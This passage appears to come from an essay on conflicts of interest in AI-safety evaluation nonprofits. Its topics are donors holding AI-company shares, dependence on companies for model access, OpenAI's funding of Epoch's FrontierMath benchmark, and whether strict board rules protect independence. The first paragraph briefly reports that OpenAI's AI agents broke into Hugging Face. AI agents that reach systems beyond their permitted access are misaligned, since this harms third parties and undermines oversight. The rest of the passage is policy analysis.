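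Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates all philanthropy based on Anthropic and OpenAI shares at $370 billion. If the holders gave away 10% of that a year, they would give about $37 billion annually. Even a tiny part of this money could transform a field as small as AI safety. One-thousandth of a year's giving would roughly match the $36.6 million that Coefficient Giving granted to Redwood Research. Redwood and METR are the two nonprofits OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

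Anthropic's revised safety policy of February 2026 calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Transformer reported that Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A critic quoted in the same article expected such donors to favour charities whose work suits their interests, and warned that the recipients could lose public credibility.

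If donors with AI shares prefer nonprofits that help companies release models safely over nonprofits that want the companies to stop, the first group will grow faster, even if no donor threatens anyone and everyone in both groups is honest. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. A funder that thought the group's strategy was poor would also have refused, so the refusal alone is weak evidence for her claim.

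The viral post linked METR's funding to Anthropic shares held by Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Coefficient. Forbes estimated the stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later put it at up to 0.8% of the company, Protos reported. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in a foundation and brought him "no personal benefit". Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares hadn't literally gone to Coefficient.

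Moskovitz's reply addresses a charge of greed, but the charity still loses money if the share price falls, as with Ruth's pledged shares. Berger's reply is about who legally owns the shares, and does not address how much they affect what Coefficient can expect to spend.

Berger had given a broader defence a few weeks earlier in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", he said, and he denied that Coefficient had the personal stakes that others have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He also said that organisations like Redwood wouldn't exist without philanthropy, because governments move slowly and their AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. In October 2025, Coefficient had conceded that too much of the field's funding came from it, and had asked other donors to correct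 its blind spots.

This is a good answer for past grants, since most of Coefficient's money came from Facebook shares, but a weaker one for future grants. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to become one of the two main vehicles for the new wealth. Transformer, which has covered this subject, discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder.

Dependence on one funder can be a problem whatever the source of the money. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists amounts for about $50 million in donations since 2022, about $48 million of it from Coefficient. Epoch also earns money from contracts, and the figures don't show that Coefficient has ever interfered. But Epoch's directors would have to think hard before risking that support, even if none of them owned shares in an AI company.

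The Next Web raises a different worry, that money for scrutinising AI will fall when AI shares fall, just as the case for scrutiny gets stronger. Epoch uses nearly the opposite argument to defend its own AI investments, saying they pay off when AI advances quickly and Epoch's work matters most. Which argument is right depends on why the shares move. A smaller budget may be enough if shares fall because progress has stalled, since there is less to test. But if they fall because a model has caused a disaster, nonprofits would lose money when the public most needed their work.

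### Access to unreleased models

A nonprofit can look for another donor, but only Anthropic can give it access to an unreleased Anthropic model. In its earlier post *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR called for outside evaluators to have formal arrangements and commitments on access, and said it did not yet have them. Without such commitments, each test depends partly on the company's goodwill.

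Suppose a nonprofit hopes to test a company's next four models. It has a 90% chance of being invited to test each one if it publishes a mild assessment now, and a 60% chance if it publishes a harsh one. The harsh assessment would mean 1.2 fewer tests on average. A director who owns no shares in the company could sincerely argue that those tests would do more good than blunter wording in this assessment, and could be right. But if the board accepted that argument every time, the nonprofit would never give the company a harsh assessment.

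Researchers without a special relationship with an AI company have had a harder time testing its models. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reviewed the policies of seven major AI companies. It found that outside researchers had to either wait for unresponsive access programmes or risk losing their accounts for breaking company rules during good-faith tests.

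Companies also need evaluators, which limits their power over them. A test does little to reassure people if the nonprofit running it never criticises anyone, and a company that cut off a critic might have to explain why. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist work on its premises for six days. The law can further reduce evaluators' dependence on companies. According to Kahn, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access. If companies must give some evaluators access, they have less to gain by threatening to withdraw it, although they may still be able to choose who gets it.

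Secrecy makes this pressure hard to see. METR sorts information about its access, its relationships with AI companies and its funding into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company made the model. If METR applied this rule to its directors, a shareholder on the board couldn't favour her company during the test, because she wouldn't know whose model it was. But the board also couldn't notice the company pressuring the researchers. FAR.AI says confidentiality agreements often prevent it from publicly discussing its tests of unreleased models.

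### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of new, very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%, and Epoch updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support. In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems still didn't know when o3 was announced that OpenAI had paid for them.

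According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark, owned them, and could see them and their solutions. Epoch planned to withhold the solutions to a set of 50 problems from OpenAI, but was still finishing that set when it published the explanation. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems but needed OpenAI's written permission to share them, so OpenAI's rivals couldn't study them as OpenAI could.

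Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Several readers wanted the agreement in writing. Others thought it missed the main danger, because a company that can run a test as often as it likes can compare dozens of small experimental models and pursue the approach that scores best, without training on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the o3 score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. The AI critic Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*).

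Epoch gave two accounts of what it was allowed to disclose. Besiroglu wrote that the contract specifically prevented it from disclosing who was paying. Epoch later said that it needed OpenAI's permission to tell the public, but had always been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor. It told only some of them. Epoch could therefore have given those who objected to working for any AI company enough information to refuse, without naming OpenAI.

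Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It has continued to do paid work for AI companies, including OpenAI. Its funding page now lists OpenAI projects including the original FrontierMath benchmark and a 2026 audit of its data, as well as projects for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. The page may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. When choosing partners, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable.

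This episode is the best evidence for the sceptics, because neither Besiroglu's apology nor Epoch's statement mentions any director's job or shares. Five directors with no financial interest in OpenAI could have approved the same contract or never seen it. A rule requiring the board to approve any contract that restricts disclosure would have been more useful than a rule about who sits on the board. One reader suggested asking Epoch whether it had other undisclosed funders and letting it answer "yes", "no" or "can't reply". The third answer would reveal that a contract was preventing Epoch from answering.

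### Jobs and friendships

Kahn notes that AI companies often try to hire the people best qualified to audit them, and offer them a great deal of money. A nonprofit researcher who hopes for such an offer has a reason to soften criticism of the company, and rules for directors don't address that incentive. The nonprofit could ask staff to report job talks with any company they are assessing, and then remove those staff from the assessment, much as Apollo does with people who have a financial interest.

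Friendships are harder to regulate. Karnofsky has noted that many Anthropic employees belong socially to the AI safety community. Transformer reported that nearly 30 of them, including three recruiters, registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. A researcher who spends weekends with Anthropic staff may come to share their view of which risks are serious, and disclosure forms do not cover that kind of influence. The same friendships give nonprofits some of their best information about what companies are doing.

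### Whether a clean board would police the other ties

Defenders of strict board rules can accept nearly all of this. They reply that the board makes the largest decisions about whether to take a company's money, sign its contract or risk its displeasure. One vote on a donations policy settles hundreds of later gifts, so a biased director could do more damage there than in a dispute over any single assessment. A board rule also takes little effort, since a nonprofit can adopt one at a single meeting. METR, by contrast, has to turn down money every year and could hardly turn down access to models. Outsiders can also check a director's employer more easily than they can find out who asked for a change to a draft.

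The reply assumes that the board learns about the other ties and acts on them. Epoch's contract shows how much can depend on terms that outsiders never see, and a board that doesn't ask for contracts won't see those terms either. A strict rule could do harm if journalists took compliance with it as proof that the whole organisation was independent.

Strict rules on money and strict rules on directors don't always go together. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, refuses donations from large technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence. One of its five directors, Jaan Tallinn, has donated to it and takes part in decisions under the same conflict policy as the others. METR may have restricted its funding without a rule on directors' jobs or shares, since its public summary contains no such rule.

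If the defenders are right, then among nonprofits that depend equally on AI companies, those with strict board rules should more often reject contracts that restrict disclosure, limit how much money they take from companies, and publish findings that a company wanted changed. If the sceptics are right, equally dependent nonprofits should behave alike whether their board rules are strict or lax, and behaviour should vary with how much of a nonprofit's money and access a company controls.

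Researchers would learn more about the effect of a board rule by following the same nonprofit before and after it changed the rule, while its funding and access stayed the same, than by comparing nonprofits at one moment. A nonprofit that cares about independence may adopt every kind of rule at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. For researchers to do this, nonprofits would have to publish the changes to draft assessments that each company requested and say which ones they accepted.

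Even then, it would take a long time to learn whether board rules make a difference. Suppose boards with strict rules published 9 out of 10 disputed assessments unchanged and boards with lax rules published 6 out of 10. If the rules made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 30% of the time.
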